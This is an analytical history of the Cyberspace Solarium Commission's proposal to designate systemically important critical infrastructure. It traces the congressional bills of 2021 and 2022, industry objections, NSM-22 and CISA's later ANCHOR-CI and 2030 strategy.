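The draft bill for 5.1.1 gave the job to the Director of National Intelligence, working with the heads of CISA and the National Security Agency, and set a deadline of December 31, 2021. It covered support for all companies, because the commission expected 5.1 to provide for designated companies. But designated companies needed the results just as much. The 5.1 bill did not provide security clearances for their staff, so many of them could not use a classified warning until someone declassified it. It also left out the report's proposed rule that sharing intelligence with a designated, U.S.-owned company is not unlawful favoritism. Recommendation 5.1.1 would have produced only a list of solutions for Congress to consider, so Congress would have created the duty to warn before anyone had fixed the causes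 of late warnings.

The commission's successor project still includes both bills among the proposals "remaining" from the 2020 report in the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Model Legislative Text*.

### Why duties and benefits came together

The commission called its proposal a "social contract". The government would need assurance that a company on which millions of people depend takes security seriously, and the company would need assurance that the government is using its own powers to help. The commission surely offered lawsuit protection partly to win industry's consent, but there are better reasons for keeping the companies' obligations and the government's help together.

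Some of the benefits depend on companies taking on the duties. A detailed warning about a flaw in a control system is of little use to a company that does not know which control systems it has. Jhangiani and Kennis similarly wrote that less mature companies need general information because they struggle to act on specifics. Reporting sends information from companies to the government, and an attack on one company is often the government's first evidence of a threat to the rest. After the Colonial attack, they noted, six days passed before CISA had information it could send to other companies at risk. CISA's acting director doubted that Colonial would have contacted the agency without the FBI.

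Offering the benefits without the duties would be hard to defend, because the government would be giving some of the country's richest companies free intelligence and immunity from their customers' claims, while leaving them with less reason to spend money on security. Imposing only the duties would be ordinary regulation, which Congress had declined to pass in 2012. The commission therefore had some grounds for thinking that only a package of both could succeed.

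### Where the bargain is weakest

The contract binds companies more firmly than it binds the government. A company that neglected its duties would face penalties, but it would have no remedy for government failures, such as a late warning or no help after an attack, and would still owe all its duties. The bill contains no money for either kind of support. CISA's staff shortage in 2026 makes the promise of technical help look even weaker than it did in 2020. The shield is the only large benefit that does not depend on an agency having enough staff, so it might have become the main reason for companies to cooperate.

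Jhangiani and Kennis's Colonial Pipeline example shows how much the intelligence benefit depends on luck. They wrote that if the company had been in the tier, the government would have been required to warn it about DarkSide, provided that the intelligence agencies had uncovered the threat in advance. Nothing suggests that the agencies had. The security standards look more promising in that case because they would have applied whether or not anyone saw the attack coming.

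The draft tells the Secretary to use existing industry practices "to the greatest extent practicable" when setting the standards. This keeps costs down and avoids rules written by people with no operating experience, but it might produce a standard that most large companies already meet. Giving them a liability shield for meeting it would then be generous and do little for security. A demanding standard would make the exchange fairer but harder to enact politically.

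To avoid repeating existing regulation, the commission wanted the certification to draw on rules that companies already followed. The bill would have made the Secretary accept an existing report that substantially met a new requirement, and the President could exempt a whole sector that already had strong enough rules and enforcement. These provisions are sensible, but they remove much of the reason for a heavily supervised company to want the tier. If the President exempted banks, for instance, they would need no new certificate, but they would also get no shield under the literal wording of section 11, which recognizes only exemptions that individual owners obtain from the Secretary. Without an exemption, banks would have to show that their existing compliance counted, which might mean considerable paperwork for small gains in security.

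The tier promised the greatest change and improvement at important companies with no security regulator, but these were also the companies the government was least prepared to regulate. They would have faced new duties, and DHS would have had to write their standards, check their certificates and bring enforcement cases itself. DHS had little experience with this kind of regulation, apart from a few programs such as the one for chemical plants.

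## The attempts to legislate, 2021 to 2022

Two ransomware attacks in spring 2021 gave the Solarium proposal its best chance in Congress. The attack on Colonial Pipeline led to fuel shortages, and the one on the meat processor JBS pushed up meat prices. In CyberScoop's *A plan to label companies vulnerable to hacking*, Suzanne Spaulding, a Solarium commissioner, said constituents had been complaining to members of Congress at town halls.

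Mark Montgomery presented the tier to a wary industry as "an alternative to 'big R' regulation". Frank Cilluffo, a commissioner, still expected "a heavy fight" and thought competing claims by congressional committees would make it harder.

Between July 2021 and July 2022, members of Congress wrote the idea into three texts. The sponsors all wanted DHS to draw up a list, but they disagreed about what a listed company should owe the government and get in return.

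### The Senate bill of July 2021

Senator King, the commission's co-chairman, introduced the *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021* with Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, and Ben Sasse, a fellow commissioner. In a press release quoted by MeriTalk, King predicted that the next attack on the scale of Pearl Harbor or 9/11 would be "cyber in nature". Most of the bill dealt with other Solarium recommendations, including a grant fund for infrastructure security and a bureau to collect statistics on cyber incidents, and only Title IV concerned SICI.

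Under Title IV the Secretary of Homeland Security "may designate entities", with a first list due within a year. Before choosing any, the Secretary would have to write criteria that took four things into account:

- how likely it is that disruption or compromise of the company would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety
- how far damage, disruption or unauthorized access would interfere with other critical infrastructure or with a national critical function
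- how much national resilience would gain if the company and the government managed risk together more closely
- how far a compromise of the company could spread through the "cyber ecosystem" or across several sectors

The last item looks like a response to SolarWinds. It resembles the extra ground for designation that Jhangiani and Kennis described in 2021, which the commission's 2020 draft bill lacked. Title IV also did not exclude commercial technology products, so a software supplier could have qualified.

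Title IV set a lower bar for harm than the 2020 draft, though, because its term "debilitating" comes from the general definition of critical infrastructure. It also didn't cap the length of the list, so the Secretary's criteria alone would have had to keep it short.

King's bill also reversed the commission staff's deliberate choice to designate systems. Title IV designated whole companies, with the Secretary to provide a timetable for adding facilities, systems and assets later. Starting with companies was probably quicker, because DHS had struggled with inventories of facilities.

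Title IV would have given a designated company no duties and no benefits. DHS would have had up to 90 days to tell the company it was on the list, and the company would have had no procedure for objecting. The Secretary would have sent Congress a plan within 180 days and then every two years for a decade, assessing possible benefits, such as intelligence support and liability protection, and possible requirements, such as performance standards and incident reporting. The liability protection under study was broader than in the 2020 draft, which had protected companies only from claims over direct harm. It extended to harm "directly or indirectly caused by a cyber incident".

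The first plan was due six months before the first list, so although studying the terms before imposing them has some merit, the Secretary would have been assessing benefits and burdens for companies that nobody had yet chosen. Congress would then have needed to pass a second law to create any of those benefits or burdens, and industry was more likely to fight that vote than any other.

On November 3, 2021, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs adopted by unanimous consent a substitute text for the bill from Senators Jacky Rosen and Maggie Hassan. The committee's report, *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021* (2022), describes the substitute as making technical changes and striking "several sections". Those sections included all of Title IV and the grant fund, and the committee gave no reason for striking them. It then approved the bill by voice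 vote, with three Republicans, Ron Johnson, Rick Scott and Josh Hawley, recorded against.

The remaining provisions were modest and included a five-year term for the director of CISA and a pilot program for sharing threat information. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost at $16 million through 2026 and found no mandates on private companies. The bill's official title still included the words "to address Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure", though no section of it did so.

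King, joined by Rosen and Hassan as sponsors, also tried to attach the act to that year's defense bill through an amendment, listed in the Congressional Record as *SA 4784*. The amendment's opening sections follow the layout of the committee's substitute, so it probably no longer included the tier. The Senate did not take up the amendment. The committee did not file its report on the act until December 19, 2022, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

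### Katko's bill and what it left out

John Katko of New York, the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced H.R. 5491, the *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* (2021), in October 2021 with Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a Republican. The bill would have required the director of CISA to designate any "element of critical infrastructure" that met the criteria. It does not define "element", but the word suggests a return to the 2020 draft's preference for systems and facilities over companies.

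The criteria resembled those in King's bill. The director would consider the likelihood of a debilitating effect and how much closer coordination would help. The director would also consider how much damage or unauthorized access would disrupt a whole category of infrastructure and impede a national critical function. In wording similar to King's, the bill let officials judge that last kind of harm for an element alone or "collectively" with the rest of its category. On a loose reading, a middling water utility might qualify because water utilities together are vital.

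Katko's bill set out a more careful procedure. Unlike the 2013 order, it let owners respond before a listing took effect. The director would make a preliminary determination and notify the owner, who would have 30 days to send further information. The determination would then become final unless that information changed the director's mind. The bill gave owners no special right of appeal to a court. Only people who needed the list for official duties would have had access to it.

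The benefits were mostly priority treatment. CISA would have put designated owners first for its voluntary monitoring services and for places in its joint cyber planning office, which brings companies and agencies together to plan defenses. The Secretary would have prioritized their applications for security clearances. Among designated owners, the CISA director would have favored those that agreed to coordinate with the agency on risk.

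That mild condition was the bill's only requirement, and its sponsors were proud of this. Their press release, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Katko, Spanberger Lead Major Effort To Secure Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure* (2021), promised meaningful benefits "without any additional burden".

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, compared the bill with the Solarium recommendation and found that the bill omitted both the security certification and the liability protection. The bill had no standards to certify companies against, and without certification there was no way to tell which companies qualified for the protection.

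The remaining provisions would have put into law a list much like the 2013 section 9 list, run by CISA, with a longer set of priorities and no exclusion for technology products. The bill provided no new money. A poorly defended company could have accepted listing, ignored the offers of help and remained poorly defended. Without the shield, a well-defended company would have gained little beyond higher priority for CISA's help.

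R Street nonetheless wanted Congress to pass the bill and add the harder provisions later. This position had some merit, because Katko's bill did not grant the shield, so Congress could still have offered it in a later law in exchange for standards. The risk was that a working list would make the job look finished, as the section 9 list had for years.

Katko's bill never had a vote in committee. ProPublica's page for the *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* lists four cosponsors and no major action after October 6, 2021, the day after Katko introduced it.

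### Voluntary or mandatory

The disagreement became public at a hearing on April 6, 2022. Jim Langevin and Yvette Clarke, the Democrat who chaired the Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity panel, objected that Katko had cited the Solarium Commission in support of a bill that imposed no security obligations. Katko acknowledged "conflicting opinions between my colleagues and myself", and other Republicans joined him in defending a voluntary approach, Nextgov reported.

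Republicans could argue from experience that companies tell the government more when they do not fear it, and CISA's usefulness has always depended on companies being willing to talk to it. Democrats could point out that years of voluntary pipeline standards had not prevented the Colonial attack.

By then Congress had settled part of the question by enacting CIRCIA, the incident-reporting law, in March 2022. Reporting had been one of the main duties in the Solarium package, and CIRCIA imposed it on hundreds of thousands of companies rather than a few hundred. This weakened the case for the tier, since the government no longer needed a list of special companies to learn about attacks on them. Congress had still not enacted the Solarium proposals for standards, certification, the shield and tailored intelligence.

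The executive branch was also developing voluntary security goals. DHS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a preliminary version for all critical infrastructure in September 2021, under a presidential memorandum issued that July.

A House Democratic aide told Nextgov that Katko, Langevin and Clarke were still negotiating and hoped to introduce a joint bill in the summer, but that getting it right mattered more than speed. They had little time, because Katko and Langevin were both leaving Congress at the end of the year.

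### Langevin's amendment of July 2022

Langevin tried to pass his proposal as part of the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2023. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach proposals to it that would not get a vote on their own. The text he filed with the U.S. House of Representatives on July 9 replaced the term SICI with "systemically important entity" (SIE).

DHS would have had a year to set criteria. The Secretary would have considered a company's importance to national critical functions and supply chains, as well as its "capacity to engage in operational collaboration" with CISA. The last criterion is strange because a company with almost no security team has little capacity to collaborate, yet may be the one that most needs attention. It makes sense if officials mainly wanted capable partners for joint operations, but much less sense if they wanted to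 find the country's weak points.

The text also referred only to disruption. King and Katko had both mentioned unauthorized access, which would cover an intruder who steals information without damaging anything. Under Langevin's text, the Secretary could have added theft through a clause allowing "any other factors", but would not have been required to.

Of the three texts, only this one capped the number of companies, at 200. After four years the Secretary could raise the cap to at most 150 percent of the old one, or 300 companies, and would then have to wait another four years before raising it again. *Cyber defense for critical infrastructure approved by House* (Demarest, 2022) and CyberScoop both reported instead that the cap could rise by 150 percent, which would have allowed 500 companies.

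The main duty was to report on dependencies. Within two years DHS would have written requirements that could oblige a company to:

- identify its critical assets, suppliers, software and services
- name the outside firms behind each dependency
- describe how it manages supply chain risk
- pass on what it knows about those firms' security controls

With answers from 200 companies, CISA could see, for example, that forty of them relied on the same obscure supplier, which none of the forty could discover alone. However, Langevin's text included no penalty for failing to report, no power to inspect, and no security standards. An interagency council led by CISA's director and the National Cyber Director, who advises the President, would only have studied "performance benchmarks" and recommended options.

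This version committed the government more firmly than any earlier one. The Director of National Intelligence would have had five days to share information about a credible threat to an identifiable company, or 24 hours if the threat was imminent, the same limits Jhangiani and Kennis had described a year earlier. Under the text, sharing intelligence with a listed company did not count as favoring it over its rivals, which removed one of the legal worries the commission had raised in 2020. After a serious incident, the Secretary would have had to contact the company promptly, stay in touch and help with recovery.

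At least one law firm misread that last provision. A Troutman Pepper note on LexBlog listed prompt contact after an attack among the burdens on companies, but Langevin's text required the Secretary to make that contact.

The amendment's section on appeals was poorly drafted. It referred to designated facilities, systems and assets, although the amendment designated companies. It also let a company present evidence that the Secretary should reverse a court's final judgment, which the Secretary has no power to do. Lawyers would presumably have fixed these errors before the bill became law.

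The House adopted the amendment by voice vote in mid-July, according to CyberScoop's *Langevin amendment to boost cyber defenses for critical infrastructure wins House approval*. The House then passed the defense bill 329 to 101.

### The four versions compared

| | Solarium staff draft, July 2020 | King's Senate bill, July 2021 | Katko's H.R. 5491, October 2021 | Langevin amendment, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
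| Who designates | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security | CISA director | Secretary, through the CISA director |
| What goes on the list | Systems, assets, facilities or functions | Companies | "Elements" of critical infrastructure | Companies |
| Harm that counts | Mass deaths or evacuation, catastrophic economic damage, severe loss of national security capabilities | Debilitating effects, harm to other infrastructure, spread through the cyber ecosystem | Debilitating effects, harm to a category of infrastructure and a national critical function | Effects of disruption on national critical functions; role in supply chains |
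| Limit on numbers | None | None | None | 200; up to 300 after four years |
| How an owner can object | Review by the Secretary, then federal court | No procedure | 30 days to submit information | Review by the Secretary, then federal court |
| Duties | Standards, incident reports, annual certificate, inspections | None; Secretary to study them | None | Reports on suppliers and other dependencies; standards only studied |
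| Government help | Threat warnings; technical help if resources allow | None; Secretary to study it | Priority for CISA services, joint planning and clearances | Warnings within five days or 24 hours; priority for services and incident response |
| Liability shield | Yes | To be studied | No | No |
| Outcome | Never enacted | Committee removed the tier | No action after referral to committee | House adopted it; the final law omitted it |

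The liability shield and the standards it was meant to reward were gone by the time any chamber voted. Langevin's version still offered intelligence and help in exchange for information about dependencies, but this was a much smaller exchange than the commission had proposed.

### Objections and replies

Banks were the earliest and most persistent opponents. In May 2021, before any bill existed, five banking associations wrote to congressional leaders that DHS standards would ignore the many state and federal rules banks already followed. They said their industry had complied with rigorous security requirements, including rules about vendors, for over 20 years. They welcomed the idea of pushing other sectors to improve.

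The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, took the same position on Langevin's amendment in a letter of July 29, 2022. They conceded that some other sectors "may warrant additional oversight", so their objection was mainly to the inclusion of banks, which they said would face "yet another layer of reporting to a different set of agencies".

Langevin had tried to meet this objection in the text. If the Secretary decided that an existing report "substantially" satisfied the new requirements, DHS would have to accept it and could not ask for another. CyberScoop's *Langevin pushes for critical infrastructure protections in annual defense bill* said that companies already reporting elsewhere would not have to report anything more to CISA, which probably overstates the relief. The banks described rules requiring them to review their vendors' security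 and give notice of incidents. Reviewing vendors is different from submitting a report that lists every vendor and what depends on it, so large banks would likely have had some new paperwork.

Montgomery replied in 2021 that the biggest banks might be well protected, but there were thousands of others. This made some sense if the tier had no size limit, but under a cap of 200 the smaller banks would not have been on the list. His stronger argument was that banks already meeting high standards would barely notice the new ones, while wastewater plants and public health organizations were much further from meeting them.

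Langevin could have exempted banks altogether, as the 2020 draft would have let the President do for a well-regulated sector. But that would have left banks out of the government's map of shared suppliers, even though two House Democrats were already worried about the sector's reliance on three cloud companies.

The bankers' objection about sensitive data was better founded. In their letter, quoted in Nextgov's *Banking Groups Urge Senators to Reject NDAA Provision as Harmful to Cybersecurity* (2022), they wrote that the supplier information would be "highly valuable to malicious actors" if stolen or improperly disclosed. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies similarly warned that the amendment would put pooled industry reports "at an elevated risk of exploitation by America's foreign adversaries".

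Montgomery played down the risk, but the amendment's wording did little to support him. The 2020 draft would have given mandatory reports the same confidentiality as information that companies volunteer to DHS, and Langevin's text had no such provision. It did require DHS to ensure that information "obtained by a systemically important entity" was properly secured, but read literally, this covers what the government sends to companies, not what companies send to the government. The drafters almost certainly meant "obtained from", but a bank's lawyer had good reason to point out the error.

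The list of names posed a smaller risk of the same kind. An attacker can tell without DHS's help that the largest banks and power companies matter, but a list of 200 might point some attackers to less familiar suppliers. The sponsors never agreed on who should see the names. The Solarium report had recommended publishing them, and Katko would have limited them to officials with a need to know. Langevin's text would have had the Secretary keep a register with contact details, but it neither provided for publishing the register nor restricted who could see it.

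Industry groups also feared that CISA would shift from helping companies to regulating them. In 2021 Matthew Eggers of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said the planned legislation, which he had not yet seen, "would regulate many private critical infrastructure entities". Langevin answered such complaints in 2022 by promising more federal support "without overburdensome regulation", and his text mostly matches that promise. CyberScoop reported after the vote that designation would let agencies examine companies' operations, but the text he filed contained no inspection power.

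Industry's suspicion was still reasonable. The interagency council would have looked for gaps in regulation and drafted legislation to close them. It would also have studied benchmarks meant to establish "a common minimum level of cybersecurity" for listed companies. Companies could expect mandatory standards to come up again once the list existed, as some supporters no doubt hoped.

Spaulding's answer was more political. She told CyberScoop in 2021 that industry is always nervous about the government telling it how to do its job, but that companies also understood they would face harsh criticism when services the public depends on broke down. This was an argument for accepting a tier before the next disaster led to something worse.

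The Information Technology Industry Council became more hostile to the idea as it took shape. In 2021 it was still reviewing a version of the proposal and said it shared the commission's priorities. By September 2022 it had signed the Chamber's letter against the amendment.

Shortly before the House vote, the Chamber also complained in a letter to every member that the amendment ignored businesses' "core policy goals", including liability protection and a federal override of state cybersecurity laws. The 2020 draft had offered both, but liability protection had been the reward for meeting mandatory standards, and the Chamber had been uneasy about regulation from the start. Companies feared the standards most, but when the sponsors dropped them, they also removed the justification for liability protection, which companies most wanted. Montgomery defended the result as an important first step.

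In the coalition's September letter, the associations said the amendment would create redundant programs and do little to improve on the status quo, but also that it would create a dangerous new concentration of data. These arguments are in tension. DHS was already identifying critical companies, so designation alone would have added little. But it was not collecting a map of those companies' suppliers, and the amendment was not redundant if that map would have been a dangerous new collection of data.

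### How the amendment disappeared

The public record of the amendment's last months is thin. The House adopted it by voice vote, so there is no roll call of who opposed it. Days later the Senate Armed Services Committee filed its own defense bill without any such provision. The committee had hardly had time to consider the House's text, so the omission was not necessarily a rejection. The bankers' letter of July 29 cannot be the reason for the omission, because it was sent after the committee filed its bill.

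The bankers' letter and the Chamber's September letter both went to the leaders of the Senate Armed Services and Homeland Security committees. Including Homeland Security was shrewd, because negotiators on a defense bill are usually reluctant to include a provision from another committee's field if that committee's leaders object. The Homeland Security committee had already removed a weaker version of the tier from King's bill by unanimous consent, eight months before the House voted on Langevin's.

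According to Friedman, Solarium leaders said in late September that they expected changes to the amendment, and the Senate planned to vote on the defense bill in October. The Senate never voted on its own version. Leaders of the armed services committees negotiated a compromise with the House, and the defense law that Congress passed in December 2022 had no section on systemically important entities.

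The sponsors were rewriting the amendment because of industry's objections, as is well documented. The claim that those objections killed it is plausible but unproven. Montgomery, who blamed the banks in particular, had spent two years promoting the proposal and was not a neutral witness. The trade associations had asked for exactly this outcome, but they did not get everything they asked for that year. Other explanations also fit the facts, including the Senate committee's earlier lack of interest, unfinished drafting, and a crowded end-of-Congress negotiation in which nobody had to vote against the tier. Lobbying probably contributed to several of these, but there is no good way to tell how much.

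### After 2022

Langevin and Katko left Congress in January 2023, and the Republicans, who had favored a voluntary approach at the April hearing, took control of the House. Congress has not enacted a company-level tier since.

Garbarino, who had cosponsored Katko's bill, was still working on critical infrastructure in 2025, when he moved that the House pass H.R. 2659. According to the Congressional Record's *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Against State-Sponsored Threats Act* entry, the bill would set up an interagency task force and require a comprehensive report on the targeting of American critical infrastructure by hackers working for the Chinese state. The bill focuses on a particular attacker rather than the importance of particular companies, but a good report on whom those hackers target would still help any official who later had to draw up a list of important companies.

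## The executive branch's list of systemically important entities

CISA was drawing up its own list of systemically important companies while Congress argued over whether to require one. A senior official told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on the National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) that the agency had worked on the list for several years, starting after the Solarium Commission's report. CISA did not need a new law for this, because officials can study companies and list the most important ones, and the 2013 executive order already required a list of those at greatest risk. But only Congress could attach new legal duties or protections to being listed.

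President Biden gave the work a formal basis on April 30, 2024, when he signed National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). It replaced the 2013 directive on critical infrastructure and named CISA the national coordinator for the effort. According to CISA's web page *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, work on the list had already begun, so on this point Biden was largely approving what CISA was doing.

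### Which companies count

*National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024) directed CISA to regularly identify the organizations that "own, operate, or otherwise control" the most important critical infrastructure. Infrastructure qualifies if its "disruption or malfunction" could cause "nationally significant and cascading negative impacts" to national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

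The memorandum keeps the 2001 statute's definition of critical infrastructure, so an official applying the test would start there and then ask how far the harm could spread. Suppose one company processes prescriptions for most of the country's pharmacies. If its systems fail, patients in every state may go without medicine, so the harm is national and spreads from a software business to health care. If the systems stay up but send pharmacies the wrong doses, that malfunction counts too.

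The 2013 test covered only cyber incidents, whereas NSM-22 covers every hazard, including storms and supply failures. But a regional catastrophe was enough to meet the 2013 test. A dam above a populated valley would easily have qualified if a hacker could open its gates. The same dam is a harder case under the 2024 wording, since a flood can kill thousands of people without cascading into other infrastructure. NSM-22 was probably not meant to drop such cases, because it also provides that the new list satisfies the section 9 requirement.

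NSM-22 has no equivalent of the 2013 exclusion for commercial technology products and consumer technology services. For large technology suppliers, this may be the most important change from 2013. The old exclusion probably does not limit the new list, because it restricts what the Secretary may identify under section 9, and NSM-22 is a separate instruction to list organizations. A software company might still argue that the new list must respect section 9's limits because it takes the place of the section 9 list.

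The memorandum requires CISA to draw on the risk assessments that sector risk management agencies (SRMAs) write for their own sectors, its own assessment of cross-sector risks, and other data about critical infrastructure. SRMAs can also propose particular companies. The quality of the list therefore depends heavily on the SRMAs, which had few resources to spare for such work. The memorandum contains no threshold in deaths or dollars and no method for comparing, say, a port with a payment network.

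### Secrecy, size and use

The list is not public, although the Solarium Commission recommended that it be. Officials on the 2024 press call said they would keep it secret, as the government had done with the section 9 list.

The passage on systemically important entities also does not require CISA to tell a company it is listed or give the company a way to object. The 2013 order provides for both. Since the new list replaces the old one, a listed company could reasonably claim that those protections still apply. Some companies must have known they were listed, because an official on the call said CISA was "revalidating" the list with industry.

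The same official said CISA's list had "less than 500 entities", so it may have been considerably longer than Langevin's amendment would have allowed.

NSM-22 gives the list two uses:

- It guides how agencies set priorities, including who gets risk information and "other operational resources" first.
- Regulators will consider it, "where appropriate", when they apply risk management requirements.

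The memorandum also suggests that intelligence agencies track their dealings with listed companies. The warnings, assessments and classified briefings it describes are for critical infrastructure owners in general, and it creates no service exclusively for listed companies, so their main advantage is priority in receiving these services.

The instruction to regulators could matter more, at least for companies that have a regulator. Officials on the call said they would look at the listed entities "in particular" when working toward minimum cybersecurity standards. The law firm Wiley titled its client alert on the memorandum *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*. But the memorandum's definition of federal departments and agencies leaves out independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Reserve and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.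 It is unclear whether the instruction binds these two agencies, which oversee many of the banks and power companies one would expect to be on the list.

### What the President could not order

A President can direct federal agencies, but he cannot use a memorandum to impose a new legal duty on a private company or stop its customers from suing it in state court. Most of the Solarium bargain therefore could not be carried out this way.

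| Solarium proposal | What NSM-22 provides | What would still need a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standards | Agencies set minimum requirements where they already have the power | Binding standards for companies with no security regulator |
| Annual certificate, inspections, penalties | Nothing specific to listed companies | All of it, unless a regulator already has such powers |
| Threat warnings | Agencies pass on specific and credible threats promptly, as far as they can | A duty that a later President could not withdraw |
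| Technical help | The list guides who gets help first | New money for staff |
| Shield against lawsuits | Nothing | All of it |
| Override of state security laws | Nothing | All of it |

Biden could have closed at least one of the gaps without Congress. Langevin's text set deadlines for the Director of National Intelligence, who works for the President, to warn companies of credible threats. Biden instead asked for warnings "to the maximum extent possible", wording that allows almost any delay.

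The memorandum did provide a way to seek new powers from Congress. It gave CISA and the SRMAs 270 days to review their existing powers, find the worst gaps in the government's ability to require minimum security, and send the White House budget office a proposal for any legislation they needed. That deadline fell on January 25, 2025, five days after Biden left office, so any proposal would have gone to an administration that was about to reconsider the whole policy.

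### Why the commission's successors still ranked it first

In September 2024, five months after NSM-22, the commission's successor project, CSC 2.0, published its annual report on the commission's remaining work. Wiley's summary, *After the Cyberspace Solarium Commission’s Successful Run, What’s Left to Do?*, reports that the commission made 82 recommendations in 2020 and that 80 percent of them were enacted, carried out or on track. "Benefits and burdens" for systemically important entities ranked first among the ten remaining priorities. Senator King, Mark Montgomery and Thomas Fanning, by then the former head of Southern Company, all agreed with the ranking.

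CISA had started identifying the companies without waiting for Congress. But there was still no arrangement in which the companies would show that they met a security baseline and get better support in return. All three men said that intelligence and information sharing was the benefit that most needed improvement, and that it had to get vastly better.

Fanning also said that a company can be systemically important while parts of it have no bearing on national security, so industry and CISA should work out what matters "at the asset level". The commission's staff had drafted the 2020 bill on that principle. NSM-22 instead listed organizations, which is quicker but doesn't specify which of a company's systems the government considers important. This matters less while listing brings no duties, but if Congress added standards, a large company would want to know whether they applied only to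 its control rooms or to every laptop it owned.

Wiley called the recommendation particularly controversial among critical infrastructure sectors and thought its earlier defeats might indicate its future chances. King was the only Solarium commissioner still in Congress.

### The 2025 review and the National Risk Register

In 2025 the Trump administration announced a review of all critical infrastructure policy, including NSM-22. Montgomery had complained that the policy was not working. In his April 2026 testimony, he called the review "much-needed" and listed the deadlines the government had missed. DHS had promised to publish the first of NSM-22's biennial national plans in 2025 but had not done so. The last completed national plan dated from 2013.

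Parts of the 2024 arrangement outlived the change of administration. CISA's web page describing the company list was still up in September 2025. The sixteen sectors were still in place in 2026, and in July of that year CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, still called the agency the "national coordinator for critical infrastructure security and resilience", the title NSM-22 gave it.

The list is harder to follow, because an agency can stop maintaining a secret list without outsiders noticing. Andersen's remarks in May 2026 suggest that CISA still thinks partly in terms of companies. He said the agency was working "to prioritize critical infrastructure owner operator entities" through a new homeland defense working group, which would also look at where adversaries were already established in networks (MeriTalk, *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*). But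 *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* (Jamison, 2026) describes the same effort as a move away from "legacy entity-level designations" and toward protecting specific defense capabilities, such as those a military base depends on.

The two descriptions can both be right. An agency that starts from a capability, such as moving troops out of Fort Bragg, has to find out which power, water and telephone companies serve the base, so it ends up with a list of companies. That list would differ from a list of companies whose failure would hurt the whole economy, and a small water utility next to a base could rank above a national payments company on it.

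Section 9 of the 2013 order separately requires a list, so if a President canceled NSM-22, DHS would still have to keep one until that section was revoked too.

In October 2026 the White House was still developing the National Risk Register with CISA's support. MeriTalk describes the register's purpose as identifying and quantifying risks to infrastructure. Such a register might rank a long failure of the eastern power grid above a shortage of chlorine for water treatment, but officials could not tell from it alone which companies to contact. It could replace the sector assessments as the main evidence for choosing companies, which might be an improvement because those assessments have been slow to appear.

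### ANCHOR-CI and the power to choose members

CISA's other, newer means of singling out companies is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which DHS established in a notice published on July 1, 2026. It replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), a framework for closed meetings between industry and government that DHS ended in March 2025. ANCHOR-CI is advisory, and its councils make recommendations to the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the notice, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026).

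There are four kinds of council. Sector councils continue the old arrangement, cross-sector councils deal with threats and dependencies that several sectors share, industry councils serve industries that straddle sectors, and regional councils each cover part of the country. Their meetings are closed to the public, but CISA must post the agendas. According to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*, members can include organizations from emerging industries. The framework runs for two years and can be renewed.

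Industries used to choose their own representatives. Now, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), the lead agency for a sector can recommend members, but CISA's director has the final say. FDD, where Montgomery works, saw an advantage in this because the director can make sure the members include organizations whose disruption would be disastrous for national security. In 2022, a panel of industry advisers had urged CISA to pay more attention to those organizations.

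CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, said ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing critical infrastructure sectors. If he is right, the director could formally add a company with a signature, which no official has been able to do before.

Other accounts of the notice do not support that reading. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA employee who worked with the old councils for more than a decade wrote that the director "now approves or removes any council member directly". HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, by a former CISA associate director, describes a power to approve councils, their leaders and their members, and to appoint additional participants. Smart Cities Dive reported the same from the DHS filing. These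 accounts all describe control over who sits on a council, so Hayden most likely used "sector" loosely to mean the council that represents it.

A seat on the information technology council would give a cloud provider or an AI lab regular private contact with officials and a say in the council's advice. It would not make the company critical infrastructure if it were not already, put it on the list of systemically important entities, or oblige it to do anything. The director could, however, use the list when choosing council members, which would give a listed company a more tangible benefit than a place in a queue.

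The selection rules still lack detail. HSToday noted that the notice omits much of what CIPAC's charter contained, including governance procedures, ethics requirements and record-keeping rules, and expected bylaws to cover them later. FDD urged CISA to publish eligibility requirements and explain its decisions. Without published requirements and explanations, a company that CISA leaves out or removes will have little idea why.

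Accounts also conflict on whether the legal protections survived. FDD wrote that ANCHOR-CI preserves those of the old council, CIPAC. Smart Cities Dive reported that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, and WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), from the water industry's information-sharing body, made the same complaint. These accounts may be describing different protections. The exemption from the open-meeting law did carry over, but the critics were concerned that regulators or litigants might use what a company says in a council against it. Errol Weiss, who runs security for the health sector's equivalent body, said that legal exposure often stops companies from sharing details of sensitive incidents. Companies that believe they are exposed will hold back information regardless of the notice's terms.

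### CISA's 2030 strategy

On October 26, 2026, CISA published a ten-page strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. It would concentrate the agency's money and effort on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage to public safety, the economy and national security. The company list is based on similar reasoning but does not appear in MeriTalk's account of the strategy.

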